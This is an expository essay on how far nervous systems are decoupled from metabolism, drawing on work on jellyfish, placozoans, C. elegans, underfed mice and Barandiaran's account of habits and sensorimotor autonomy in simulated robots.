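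Neurons separate signalling from upkeep much better than a bacterium can, but not completely. Every spike uses energy, and the calcium that enters a neuron when it fires can set off lasting chemical changes, including some that strengthen its synapses.

Barandiaran argues that metabolism requires only that behaviour bring in enough matter and energy, which leaves many behaviours possible. Anatomy narrows the range, as in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses are arranged in nearly the same way in every individual. Barandiaran and Moreno hold that in most nervous systems, anatomy and bodily signals such as hunger still leave much of the neural activity undetermined, and that this activity organizes itself. Their main example is the central pattern generator, a small circuit whose neurons drive one another into a steady rhythm.

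Their test of prediction applies here too. They expect the electrical states of other neurons and the animal's sensory and motor contact with its environment to predict neural activity much better than the chemistry inside the neurons and the condition of the metabolic organs alone.

The work on *Clytia* is about as close as the jellyfish evidence comes to such a test. The model that matched the recordings used only the local connections between neurons, with no metabolic variables. When the experimenters destroyed the folding neurons, the folding stopped. Hierarchical decoupling would predict these results, but they support it only weakly because the model was not compared with one based on metabolism.

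The result of such a competition would probably depend on how far ahead the models had to predict. Jokura and Jékely note that hunger changes *Clytia*'s folding. Activity in neighbouring neurons may best predict whether the bell will fold in the next second, while the time since the last meal may better predict how often it will fold in the next hour. Barandiaran and Moreno can accept this, since they say only that metabolic states *alone* predict poorly. But the test has no definite result until someone specifies the timescale. Their case is strongest for the moment-to-moment control of movement.

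### Did nervous systems begin by linking sensors to muscles?

Barandiaran and Moreno describe early nervous systems as networks that coordinated sensors with effectors (muscles and other body parts that act). Many biologists start from a similar picture, in which the simplest nervous system is one neuron connecting one sensor to one effector. Keijzer (2015), in *Moving and sensing without input and output*, calls this the input–output view and illustrates it with Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, small carts with wires running from sensors to motors.

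Such a cart has working motors before anyone connects the wires, whereas an early animal had soft tissue made of many contractile cells, which could move the body only if they contracted in a suitable order. Keijzer therefore proposes that the first nervous systems coordinated this tissue, and that links from particular sensors to particular muscles came later. Keijzer, van Duijn and Lyon had earlier named this idea the skin brain thesis in *What nervous systems do*. The thesis builds on the work of the zoologist Carl Pantin.

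Keijzer's scenario starts with a sheet of cells that can both contract and pass on excitation. Each cell signals to its immediate neighbours by releasing chemicals, so a wave of contraction can cross the sheet. Later, a few cells grow long extensions and signal to cells further away, forming a nerve net. *Elementary nervous systems* recounts Pantin's view that this helps because the net conducts faster than the sheet, so the whole tissue can contract at once and change the shape of the body. Once long connections exist, muscle can shift to the inside of the body and neurons can cluster elsewhere, eventually in a brain, and the animal only then begins to resemble one of Braitenberg's carts.

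Keijzer extends the idea to sensing. A contracting sheet has to correct its patterns of movement as the body grows, tires or suffers damage. An obstacle that blocks a contraction would also disturb the pattern, so the animal could detect the shape of a surface without a dedicated sense organ, much as a blind person can feel the ground through a cane.

The evidence for this history is indirect, and Keijzer presents it as hypothetical. *Modeling spontaneous activity across an excitable epithelium* offers some support from a computer simulation of such a sheet. Fossils do not show how the first nervous systems worked and give only a rough idea of when they appeared. Fossil burrows mark the start of the Cambrian period, 541 million years ago. An animal needs muscles and neurons to burrow actively, so nervous systems are probably older than that. Some genetic estimates place the splits between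 major animal lineages before 635 million years ago, but researchers disagree about how to reconcile these dates with the fossils.

Genetics also shows that some components of synapses are older than animals, since choanoflagellates, the single-celled relatives of animals, have several of them. This fits Keijzer's suggestion that cells signalled chemically to their neighbours before any had long extensions. It fits equally well with rival theories that Jokura and Jékely call "chemical first", as opposed to "wiring first" theories such as Keijzer's. In chemical-first theories, secretory cells coordinated whole tissues with diffusing signals before the first neurons joined this chemical network.

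Keijzer's proposal is compatible with hierarchical decoupling, but if he is right, neural activity may have gained some independence from metabolism well before it became a distinct layer of control. In the early sheet he describes, a wave of excitation could spread without metabolism dictating its path. The cells that carried the wave were also the cells that contracted, so the sheet had no separate controller. Bich and colleagues require a dedicated subsystem for regulation, and by that standard the sheet's activity would hardly count.

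### Sponges, placozoans and comb jellies

Living animals offer a partial check on these ideas, because some lack neurons and others have neurons but use them in unexpected ways.

| Animal | Neurons | Muscle cells | Main way of moving | How its cells coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponge | No | No | Adults mostly stay in place but can contract | Chemical signals; electrical signals in glass sponges |
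| Placozoan | No | No | Gliding on cilia | Peptides and other secreted molecules |
| Comb jelly | Yes | Yes | Swimming with cilia | Nerve nets and peptides |
| Jellyfish | Yes | Mostly contractile sheets | Contracting the bell | Nerve nets and peptides |

Sponges have no neurons or muscle cells, but they contract their whole bodies to flush debris from their feeding canals. *MRTF specifies a muscle-like contractile module in Porifera* traces these contractions to cellular machinery like that of muscle. *ATP and glutamate coordinate contractions in the freshwater sponge Ephydatia muelleri* identifies two small molecules that coordinate them in one species. One is ATP, which is best known as a fuel but here acts as a signal between cells. Glass sponges conduct electrical signals through fused tissue, but the signals' only effect is to stop the feeding current.

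Contractile tissue can work without neurons, which is consistent with Keijzer's proposed order of events. But this does not establish that order, because sponges use their contractions to clear canals rather than to travel.

Placozoans are flat animals about a millimetre across that graze on algae. In *Coordinated Feeding Behavior in Trichoplax, an Animal without Synapses*, Smith, Pivovarova and Reese (2015) filmed the placozoan *Trichoplax* feeding. When it glides over a patch of algae, the cilia stop beating across the whole animal. At the same time, of the cells that can release a substance to burst the algae, only those nearby do so. The animal waits while it takes in the contents, then glides on. It combines control of the whole body with precise local action using six types of cell and no synapses.

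Peptides appear to provide much of this coordination. *Neuropeptidergic integration of behavior in Trichoplax adhaerens, an animal without synapses* (Senatore, Reese and Smith, 2017) reports that adding one kind of peptide to the water stopped the cilia, as in a natural feeding pause. Cells containing this kind of peptide make up only 4% of the lower surface and sit mainly around the edge. Arnellos and Keijzer describe how such cells relay the signal, each prompting others to secrete, which would be faster than diffusion alone. *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans* (Nikitin, Romanova and colleagues, 2023) reports that smaller molecules, including glutamate, also coordinate movement and feeding.

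All this happens slowly. Nikitin and colleagues measured rhythms of one cycle every 50 to 500 seconds. According to *Placozoan secretory cell types implicated in feeding, innate immunity and regulation*, one peptide makes the whole animal contract in under a minute, while another takes more than seven minutes to make it spread out. Chemical control may be even slower when the animal releases the peptides itself. The experimenters added them to the water, so they could reach cells all over the surface without having to travel through the animal from the cells that normally release them.

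A body can therefore coordinate itself without neurons. Barandiaran and Moreno's claim is only about fast and varied movement in large bodies, so sponges and placozoans are not counterexamples. But their contrast between chemical and neural signals is too sharp, because neurons often signal by diffusion too.

*Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, shows this within a single animal. Its body wall has an inner and an outer layer, each with its own nerve net. Researchers who reconstructed the inner net of one small *Hydra* from electron-microscope images found 20 neurons and no chemical synapses, either between the neurons or from neurons to contractile cells. The neurons probably signal to each other through direct electrical contacts and affect the contractile cells by releasing substances that diffuse to them. Jokura and Jékely suggest that this is enough for the slow squeezing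 movements of feeding, whereas the fast contractions of the whole body depend on the outer net, which does have synapses. This division fits the diffusion estimate well, because the movements that rely on diffusing signals are slow.

Comb jellies are transparent marine predators that look like jellyfish but belong to a separate lineage. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, reconstructed part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly and found that its five neurons shared one continuous membrane. The neurons had no synapses between them, although the net did form synapses with the cells that drive the swimming cilia. According to *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, these were tiny, newly hatched animals, so the fused net may not persist in adults or occur in other species.

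A fused net could still carry signals that metabolism does not dictate, but it is less clear whether it could route them selectively. Barandiaran and Moreno attribute much of the nervous system's power to synapses that connect particular neurons with particular strengths, and a net without internal synapses lacks these specific connections. Jokura and Jékely say that nobody yet knows whether activity in these nets spreads through the whole net or stays within regions. They also report that when two injured comb jellies fuse into one animal, the two halves come to contract in the same rhythm, a sign of how readily the nets connect.

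The difference between comb jelly nerve nets and other nerve nets is also relevant to how many times neurons evolved. If comb jellies branched off before sponges and placozoans, as some genetic studies indicate, then either neurons evolved twice or sponges and placozoans lost them. Burkhardt and colleagues think the resemblance between comb jelly nets and jellyfish nets may be superficial. Two separate origins would strengthen the case that moving animals gain something important from neurons. But Jokura and Jékely warn against treating any living nerve net as a relic of the first one, because many are highly specialized.

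Comb jellies also show that an animal can have neurons and muscles without the way of life that Barandiaran and Moreno have in mind. They swim by beating rows of cilia and use their muscles mainly to hold their shape and handle food. Arnellos and Keijzer infer that moving by contraction depends on the organization of the whole body. The animal has to develop to a standard plan so the same pattern of contractions reliably produces the same movement. It also needs a gut that can handle large pieces of food and a way to get oxygen and nutrients to every working cell. Of the four early-branching groups that Arnellos and Keijzer compare, only the cnidarians, which include jellyfish and *Hydra*, combined all this with contraction as their main means of movement.

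## How the nervous system remains tied to the body

A neuron can change the timing of its spikes without using much more energy, but it needs a constant supply of energy to spike at all. The human brain makes up less than 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the calories a person eats. Hunger also changes how neurons respond to sights and smells, and neurons in turn control how the body burns fat, grows and matures.

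### What neural activity costs

The brain uses most of its signalling energy to pump out the sodium that enters neurons when they receive signals and when they fire. Pumping out three sodium ions takes one molecule of ATP. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, combined anatomical and electrical measurements from rodents to estimate where the energy goes, and concluded that spikes use the largest share, at 47%.

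This figure was too high because it relied on a measurement from squid. In a squid's giant axon, potassium starts to flow out while sodium is still flowing in. The two currents partly cancel, so the axon lets in about four times as much sodium as the change in voltage requires. The currents overlap much less in the main neurons of the mammalian cortex, where the ratio is 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) redid the calculation with this lower ratio in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

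As a rough correction, suppose the old budget was 100 units of energy, of which spikes used 47. At the new ratio, spikes need 47 × 1.24/4, or about 15 units. The other 53 units stay the same, so the total drops to 68. Spikes now account for just over a fifth of the total, and the 34 units used to receive signals account for half.

| Use of signalling energy in the cortex | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate |
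| --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving cells | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Everything else | 6% | 9% |

Both budgets are models that assume the average neuron fires four times a second. They also leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, which uses between a quarter and a half of the brain's total energy. Researchers are still revising the figures. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle vesicles, the small sacs in which neurons store neurotransmitter. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* estimates that synapses use 80% of the brain's energy, whereas Howarth and colleagues calculated that they use 59% of the signalling energy in the cortex.

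The brain's total energy use is a poor guide to what it is doing. In a review described in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues estimated that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only 5% more energy than rest. Howarth and colleagues found something similar in their model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Doubling the basic firing rate of its large output neurons, called Purkinje cells, from 50 to 100 spikes a second raised the region's energy use by only 8%, because the far more numerous cells that process the input use most of the energy.

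This supports Barandiaran and Moreno's claim that energy powers neural signals without determining their effects. But it also means that an animal cannot save much energy by thinking less, and must supply its nervous system even when it isn't using it.

The energy supply also rules out some patterns of neural activity. Attwell and Laughlin predicted that brains would use codes in which no more than 15% of neurons are active at once, since this gets more computing out of the same energy. The philosophers Colaço and Haueis argue more generally in *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* that the brain's energy use limits which computations it can carry out. Such a limit still leaves an enormous number of possible patterns and does not determine which of them occur.

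The brain has very little energy in reserve. Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden*, explain that nerve terminals, the ends of neurons that release neurotransmitter, do not store enough ATP to keep working, so they have to make it as they use it. They use a lot even when idle, because protons constantly leak out of the synaptic vesicles and pumps use ATP to put them back. This pumping accounts for up to 44% of a resting synapse's energy use, and it is one reason nerve terminals fail so soon when their fuel runs out.

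Rossen, Kabat and Anderson (1943), in *Acute arrest of cerebral circulation in man*, stopped the flow of blood to young men's brains with an inflatable cuff around the neck, and the men lost consciousness within about ten seconds. Low blood sugar takes longer to cause unconsciousness because the blood and tissues still contain some glucose.

In the simple model of a controller with an energy store, the size of the store determined how long the controller could run without new supply. An animal has two such stores. Its fat can last for days or weeks, so it has a great deal of freedom over when to eat. The brain's own reserve lasts for seconds, so the brain depends almost constantly on the heart and lungs.

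### Vision in underfed mice

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) found in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* that a moderate shortage of food affects vision. If metabolism only powered the brain, this should not happen as long as the brain still had enough fuel.

The researchers gave one group of adult male mice as much food as they wanted and restricted another group's food until the mice weighed 85% of their starting weight, which took two to three weeks. Before most of the recordings, all the mice could eat until they were full, so the researchers could study the effects of a long food shortage separately from those of immediate hunger. They recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice, with their heads held still, watched a film of natural scenes.

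The excitatory currents that these neurons received were 29% smaller in the underfed mice than in well-fed mice, so the researchers calculated that the neurons used 29% less ATP to reverse them. A fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the underfed mice used energy more slowly. Yet their neurons fired just as often.

Two changes in the neurons made up for the weaker input. The neurons' electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold. But these changes also amplified random fluctuations, so a small input that would normally have no effect was more likely to trigger a spike. Neurons in the visual cortex typically respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles.

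The loss affected only fine distinctions. A computer program using the neurons' activity could tell an outdoor scene from one inside the mouse's cage equally well in both groups, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place when the mice were underfed. The researchers also trained mice to swim towards one striped pattern and avoid another. The two groups did equally well when the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but the underfed mice did worse at 7.5 degrees.

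The neurons seem to have lost precision because of low leptin, not a lack of fuel in the brain. Leptin is a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the amount of fat in the body. After the underfed mice had eaten, their blood glucose was no different from the other group's, but their leptin was still low and their neurons were still less precise. When the researchers gave underfed mice leptin for ten days, the neurons' precision returned to normal. The cortex was therefore responding to a signal about the body's reserves before those reserves ran out.

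The same group later studied female mice in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki et al., 2024). They had to cut the females' food by 39%, compared with 27% for males, to produce the same 15% weight loss. Even so, leptin fell by 72% in the males but only 28% in the females, and the females' drop was not statistically significant. The females' neurons also showed no significant loss of precision or reduction in energy use. This fits the idea that the cortex responds to leptin and not directly to food intake. But the study was too small to compare the sexes directly or to rule out a smaller effect in females. Its recordings of male neurons also came from the earlier experiment, so it did not independently replicate the original result.

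These findings do not refute local decoupling as Barandiaran and Moreno define it, because they claim only that metabolism does not fully determine neural activity. The findings would refute the stronger claim that metabolism has no moment-to-moment effect on neurons, since the shortage of food changed the chance that a particular input would make a neuron fire, even in a part of the brain with no special connection to eating. Someone who knew a mouse's leptin level could estimate how precisely its neurons would respond to a striped pattern, but could not tell which pattern was on the screen. The steady firing rate also supports decoupling, since neurons that simply followed the supply of energy would have fired less.

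The experiment therefore shows that the cortex is only partly decoupled from metabolism. Metabolism adjusts how much energy the cortex uses for precision, but what the animal sees still largely determines which neurons fire.

A nervous system that exceeded this limit could endanger the animal. Padamsey and colleagues describe earlier work showing that hunger shuts down the neural pathways that form long-term memories in fruit flies. When experimenters switched these pathways back on, the hungry flies could form the memories again, but significantly fewer flies survived.

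### Hunger in a worm with 302 neurons

Leptin acts over days, but an animal also has to adjust its behaviour within minutes or hours of its last meal. Biologists can study this in unusual detail in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, because they have mapped nearly all the connections between its neurons. The worm has no blood vessels and lives on bacteria in rotting plants. Bechtel and Bich (2023) use it in *Using neurons to maintain autonomy* to examine how a nervous system keeps an organism alive.

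The connections between the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans do not by themselves determine what it will do, because neuromodulators can make the same circuit process the same input differently. Neuromodulators spread through the fluid in the worm's body and reach neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Only 18 neurons release the group of neuromodulators that includes serotonin and dopamine, but 251 have receptors for them. Bechtel and Bich describe neuromodulators as setting an agenda, which faster signals at synapses then carry out.

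A feeding worm alternates between roaming, when it moves quickly forward and seldom turns back, and dwelling, when it moves slowly, reverses often and eats. Each state can last for tens of minutes. Starvation leads one group of neurons to release octopamine, which promotes roaming. Another group detects food in the pharynx, the muscular tube that grinds up bacteria, and releases serotonin, which slows the worm down and makes the pharynx pump faster. Each group inhibits the other, so the worm tends to stay in one state and then switch quickly.

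Hunger also changes how much danger a worm will accept. In an experiment Bechtel and Bich describe, researchers placed worms inside a ring of concentrated solution that could dry them out. 30% of well-fed worms crossed it. When there was an attractive smell on the other side, 80% did, and the proportion was even higher among worms that had gone without food for one or five hours.

The worm's danger-sensing neurons excite another pair of neurons, which trigger a retreat. This pair also releases tyramine, a neuromodulator that makes the danger-sensing neurons more sensitive, so the response to danger reinforces itself. An attractive smell weakens this response by inhibiting the pair. Hunger weakens it by reducing how much tyramine the worm makes. Mutant worms that cannot make tyramine cross the ring more readily, as hungry worms do.

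Sometimes a product of metabolism acts on the nervous system almost directly. Starved worms that find food again pump it in faster than well-fed worms. The worm's body makes kynurenic acid from tryptophan, a component of protein, and this acid normally limits how much of a feeding-promoting peptide certain neurons release. Starved worms have none of the acid, so the neurons release more of the peptide. Because the concentration of a metabolite controls this neural signal, these neurons, like the lac repressor, are independent of some metabolite concentrations but not all.

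The worm evidence adds to the jellyfish evidence by showing that hunger can reverse what an animal does next, not only change how often it does something over the long run. Carbon dioxide repels a well-fed worm and attracts a starved one, so a model that included the worm's senses but not its hunger could not predict which way it would move.

Barandiaran and Moreno could reply that hunger has this effect by changing the state of the nervous system, and that a model of the nervous system would already include it. But their test of prediction refers to the electrical states of neurons, and much of the change that hunger causes in the worm's nervous system is chemical. To make good predictions, the model would need to include the levels of octopamine, serotonin and tyramine. Including them would preserve the claim that the nervous system has its own dynamics, but would make the contrast between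 electrical signalling and body chemistry less sharp. Bechtel and Bich instead say that the worm's neurons, unlike an electronic computer, are highly integrated with the chemical processes they control.

### How neurons control metabolism and growth

The neurons that respond to hunger also change what the body does with its food. When a worm leaves a patch of bacteria, some of its sensory neurons release glutamate, which makes it turn repeatedly and search nearby for about 15 minutes before moving farther away. Bechtel and Bich report that researchers credit the same signal with stopping the pharynx and starting the breakdown of stored fat. The signal also leads cells to digest some of their own components, which provides materials when no food is coming in.

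The most drastic example is the dauer state, a form of suspended development. A young larva has a pair of neurons that detect chemicals released by other worms, so it can tell when the population is dense enough to exhaust the food. These neurons normally release peptides that keep development going. Crowding, extreme heat or actual starvation stops the release, and the larva begins to prepare for the dauer state. If there is enough food after all, it returns to normal development. Otherwise its outer layer thickens, its body narrows, its pharynx changes shape, and it stores more fat. Researchers have found more than 8,000 genes whose activity differs in this state. A worm can survive in it for up to four months, compared with a usual lifespan of about one month. Once the worm detects enough food, it needs about 20 hours to resume normal development.

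The neurons that control the dauer state meet Bich and colleagues' conditions for regulation much more clearly than bacterial steering does, because they change the worm's metabolism and growth.

Sleep is a milder case. An injured or infected worm sleeps, probably to repair itself. But a worm that is short of energy sleeps less after such damage, and the researchers who found this inferred that it delays repairs until it has the energy for them. Here the nervous system is managing the body's competing needs, including food and repair.

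Many animals combine neural control with hormones. The larva of a cnidarian such as a jellyfish or coral swims until it detects suitable chemicals on a surface. In some species, nerve cells at its front end then release peptides that trigger its transformation into a polyp. In mammals, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, directs the glands that control growth, reproduction and the speed of metabolism. It also contains many receptors for leptin, a hormone released by fat cells, so the amount of body fat affects the part of the brain that controls eating and energy use.

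Members of the San Sebastián school conclude that the nervous system is the centre that makes a many-celled animal a single agent, because it coordinates behaviour with metabolism and development. Bechtel and Bich agree that it coordinates these, but emphasize that the worm's nervous system does so without a central controller. Separate small circuits handle feeding, retreat and sleep, and influence one another through shared neurons and neuromodulators. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because by "centre" the school means a system that regulates the whole body, wherever its neurons are, and it counts the jellyfish's scattered nerve net as one.

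### Does a nervous system need behaviour?

The nervous system depends on the body to keep it alive, and the body depends on the nervous system to find food. The San Sebastián school calls this two-way dependence constitutive-interactive closure, meaning that self-maintenance makes action possible and action sustains self-maintenance. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) describe it similarly in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. An agent can deal with danger only if its nerves and hormones have prepared its body to act, and in risky surroundings it must act to secure the conditions its body needs.

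In this form, the principle applies to a bacterium as well as to a mouse. Some members of the school go further and argue that an animal with a nervous system would lose it, and eventually its whole body, if it were prevented from acting, even if someone else fed it. In their view, moving and sensing keep an animal's neurons active, and neurons need this activity to survive. They contrast such animals with the alga *Volvox*, whose reproductive cells can grow and divide in the light after they have been separated from the swimming colony.

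The argument is that a nervous system needs neural activity, and that it needs behaviour to produce that activity. Different experiments bear on each claim.

Experiments on paralysis count against the idea that the nervous system needs behaviour to develop. For *The development of behavior in vertebrates experimentally removed from the influence of external stimulation*, Carmichael (1926) raised frog and salamander embryos in an anaesthetic that kept them motionless while others developed normally. When he moved the drugged embryos to fresh water, the others were already swimming. Within half an hour the drugged ones were swimming too, and many were hard to tell apart from the rest. Their nervous systems had developed the circuits for swimming without any practice.

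Paralysis can even preserve neurons. A chick embryo normally produces more motor neurons than it needs, and many of them die before it hatches. When Pittman and Oppenheim blocked the signals from nerves to muscles during this period of cell death, more of the neurons survived (*Neuromuscular blockade increases motoneurone survival during normal cell death in the chick embryo*, 1978).

Adults can also keep a working brain with very little behaviour. People with locked-in syndrome can usually move only their eyes, but with tube feeding and nursing care they can live for years and remain alert. They do still see, hear and communicate. Dauer worms can stay mostly motionless for up to four months and then recover, though they still react to touch and occasionally stand on their tails and wave. Both cases show that a nervous system can survive with far less behaviour than usual, but not that it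 could survive with none.

Loss of sensory input does more damage, especially early in life. Wiesel and Hubel (1963), in *Single-cell responses in striate cortex of kittens deprived of vision in one eye*, closed one eye of young kittens for two to three months. Afterwards, hardly any of the cells they tested in the visual cortex responded to that eye, but most responded normally to the other. The cells had survived, but the kittens had lost particular connections. Similar treatment had no such effect on an adult cat.

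In other cases the neurons themselves die. Mostafapour and colleagues removed the inner ear on one side in mice of different ages (*Patterns of cell death in mouse anteroventral cochlear nucleus neurons after unilateral cochlea removal*, 2000). In five-day-old mice, the operation killed 61% of the neurons in the part of the brainstem that receives signals from that ear. In two-week-old mice, it killed fewer than 1%. This supports the idea that some neurons need input to survive, but only during a short period of development. The operation also removed any chemical support that the ear's nerve cells had provided, so the loss of signals may not have been the only cause of death.

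*Synaptic assembly of the brain in the absence of neurotransmitter secretion* (Verhage et al., 2000) describes mice without Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need to release neurotransmitter. Without it, there was almost no communication between their neurons. Their brains still formed the usual layers, long-distance connections and synapses, but then the neurons began to die, and the damage spread through much of the brain. The mice could not move and died at birth.

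Verhage and colleagues took this as evidence that a brain can assemble without synaptic signals but cannot last without them, but later experiments pointed to a different cause of the cell deaths. Heeroma and colleagues (2004), in *Trophic support delays but does not prevent cell-intrinsic degeneration of neurons deficient for munc18-1*, removed Munc18-1 only from the Purkinje cells of otherwise normal mice. These cells still received signals from healthy neighbours but died anyway, while the neurons around them survived. Heeroma and colleagues concluded that the lack of synaptic activity could not explain the deaths, and that neurons must need Munc18-1 for some other purpose.

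The brains without neurotransmitter release show that much of a mammal's brain can form without behaviour or normal synaptic signalling. This contradicts the claim that an animal's early development generally depends on its own movements. The brains are weaker evidence about neuron survival, because they do not show that mature neurons die when they become inactive.

Part of the stronger claim still holds in a weaker form. Neural activity selects and maintains particular connections, and some young neurons die without input. Behaviour normally provides much of that activity, but experimenters and carers can substitute for much of what behaviour does.

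An animal would soon die if its nervous system stopped driving its breathing and gut and adjusting its heartbeat, and a defender of the stronger claim might count this control as action. But most of it maintains the body rather than acting on the surroundings, and a ventilator can take over the breathing. On the present evidence, an animal that cannot move but is fed and ventilated would lose muscle, and perhaps some of its skills, long before it lost its nervous system.

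## Whether neural activity can set norms of its own

A nervous system has to help keep its body alive, and the body determines what that takes. Barandiaran and Moreno describe this in terms from the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A few essential variables, such as blood sugar, have to stay within limits, called viability boundaries, or the animal dies. For the animal as a whole, these limits are its own, because they follow from the way it builds and maintains itself. But Barandiaran and Moreno concede that, from the standpoint of sensing and moving, the limits come from outside, since metabolism sets them.

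This concession makes the nervous system look more like a thermostat, which works to a standard that someone else chose. If the body supplies every standard by which neural activity can succeed or fail, the nervous system has great freedom in how it meets those standards but cannot set its own.

Some members of the school think that neural activity can also give rise to norms other than those of metabolism. They propose that these norms arise when patterns of sensing and moving come to maintain themselves, somewhat as a cell does.

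### What bodily needs leave open

The energy store allowed the controller to follow many different feeding schedules. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly argue that real nervous systems have so many possible states that metabolic needs alone could not specify which should occur.

By a rough count, even a small nervous system has far more possible states than the body's signals have combinations. Suppose a body sends its nervous system ten signals, such as hunger and thirst, each with ten levels. These signals have 10 billion possible combinations. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, each counted only as active or inactive, have 2³⁰², or about 10⁹¹, possible states. If these states were divided equally among the signal combinations, each combination would still leave about 10⁸¹ possible states. Anatomy rules out most of them, but it does so before the animal has met any particular situation.

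Metabolic needs may leave room for other norms, but that does not show that neural activity has any. Metabolic needs also do not determine which way a person's hair falls, and this does not make one way correct and another incorrect. The proposal needs a standard that neural activity can fail to meet and an explanation of where that standard comes from.

Barandiaran offers cases in which behaviour seems to have such a standard. A backgammon player can make a bad move without any bodily harm. If an experimenter artificially makes someone thirsty, that person really intends to drink, even though their body doesn't need water. People also take calculated risks that kill them, though the calculation may have been good. In each case, the behaviour can be judged differently from its effect on the body.

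Other theorists accept the cases but still trace the norms back to the body. Christensen, Bickhard and the philosopher Cliff Hooker recognize only biological autonomy and regard it as the ultimate source of all norms. On their view, cognition is distinguished by the complexity of an organism's interactions. They could say that thirst normally serves the body, and that an artificial thirst derives its purpose from the normal one. The backgammon case doesn't settle the question either, since the standard for a good move comes from the rules of a game that other people invented. These examples show that bodily benefit is a poor measure of whether someone has acted well, but they don't show whether neural activity generates the better measure.

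### Bittorio and the closed nervous system

Varela answered this question earlier by describing the nervous system as a closed network, in which a change in neural activity always leads to further changes in neural activity. On this view, what matters to the system depends on its own organization, not on features of the world that an observer might pick out.

Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch illustrated the idea in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with a simple computer model called Bittorio. It is a cellular automaton made of a ring of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on the current values of the cells connected to it. The ring moves through an environment of random 0s and 1s, which can change the values of some of its cells. They chose rules under which an odd number of these disturbances in sequence sent the ring into a different pattern than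 an even number did, although nothing in the ring explicitly represented odd or even numbers. They concluded that Bittorio's closed organization picks out something significant from a random background.

Barandiaran objects that Bittorio has closure but cannot act. It cannot change its environment or its position in it, so nothing it does affects what it encounters next. The environment is also random, so it has no regularities that action could exploit. Yet the book that introduces Bittorio holds that cognition grows out of recurring patterns of perception and action.

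Bittorio's cells also keep updating no matter what pattern they are in, and no pattern helps keep the ring in existence. By the standards of the organizational account, Bittorio can therefore respond to odd sequences, but its responses cannot count as good or bad.

Varela revised the idea in 1992, writing that closure meant the network's activity feeds back on itself, not that the network is isolated from the world. The coherence he had in mind involved the senses and muscles as well as the neurons between them. But he built no model of this kind of closure.

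Miguel Aguilera, Barandiaran and others later used a simulated robot to show what such a model would have to include. The robot steers towards a light using two coupled oscillators, which very crudely represent the sensory and motor parts of a brain. The researchers tracked how far the oscillators were out of step. They recorded one robot's sensor input as it moved freely, then played the recording into an identical robot, whose movements had no effect on its input.

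The two robots received the same input, but their internal activity differed. The free robot's oscillators kept to a distinctive pattern, while the second robot's passed through almost the whole range of possible states. A slight difference in starting conditions, or a little random noise, was enough to make their activity diverge. The free robot still reached the light when the researchers added noise, because any error changed what it sensed next and so led to a correction.

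The pattern therefore depends on a loop that runs from the oscillators to the wheels, through the robot's position to the sensor, and back. Even the right input won't sustain the pattern unless it arrives in step with the oscillators. Barandiaran concludes that closure should include the loop of sensing and moving, though he allows that a good enough simulation of that loop would work as well. The result shows what sustains the pattern but does not yet establish that the pattern is a norm.

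### Habits and networks of habits

Barandiaran's candidate for a self-sustaining pattern is the habit, which he defines as a pattern of sensing and moving that reinforces the mechanisms that produce it. This is more than an automatic response to a stimulus. Someone who always cycles to work by the same route strengthens the brain connections that make the route easy to follow, and so becomes likely to take it again the next day. If roadworks close the route for a year, the connections may weaken and the habit may disappear.

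A habit therefore has conditions of survival, much as the protocell did. It has to recur often enough, in surroundings that allow it, and without varying so much that it becomes something else. Barandiaran regards this as a first approximation to a norm, but he does not think a single habit makes an agent.

For that, Barandiaran turns to the way habits depend on one another. The psychologist William James called animals "bundles of habits". One habit can prepare the way for another, compete with it, or form part of it. Barandiaran and Moreno had already proposed in *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* (2006) that a system is cognitive when it compensates for disturbances to preserve this kind of web, in which each pattern depends on others for its stability. Barandiaran says an agent has sensorimotor autonomy when its behaviour serves mainly to keep its habits working together,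 so that it can keep behaving coherently.

This reverses the relation with which Barandiaran and Moreno began, in which behaviour serves metabolism by getting food. For a network of habits, hunger is one more disturbance to accommodate. Barandiaran accepts that the network and the body influence each other, but claims that the body's needs are not the only standard that applies.

The analogue of death is a breakdown from which the network cannot recover. A person who puts on goggles that invert the visual field at first reaches in the wrong direction and stumbles. Many habits fail together, though the body is unharmed. In the psychologist Ivo Kohler's experiments, people who wore such goggles long enough learned to move about in them. If the disruption had instead destroyed their ability to behave coherently, they would have lost their sensorimotor autonomy while their metabolism continued.

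Aguilera, Barandiaran and others made this measurable in a second robot, which has three oscillators and two lights to choose from. It spontaneously switches its preference between the lights, and its connections change as it moves. The researchers mapped its activity, drawing a dot for each pattern of coordination among the oscillators and a line for each transition between patterns. The map had dozens of dots, even with only three oscillators. Some patterns occurred when the robot was approaching one of the lights, and others when it was uncommitted and its surroundings could tip it either way. A copy of the robot that received recorded input produced different patterns, with different transitions between them.

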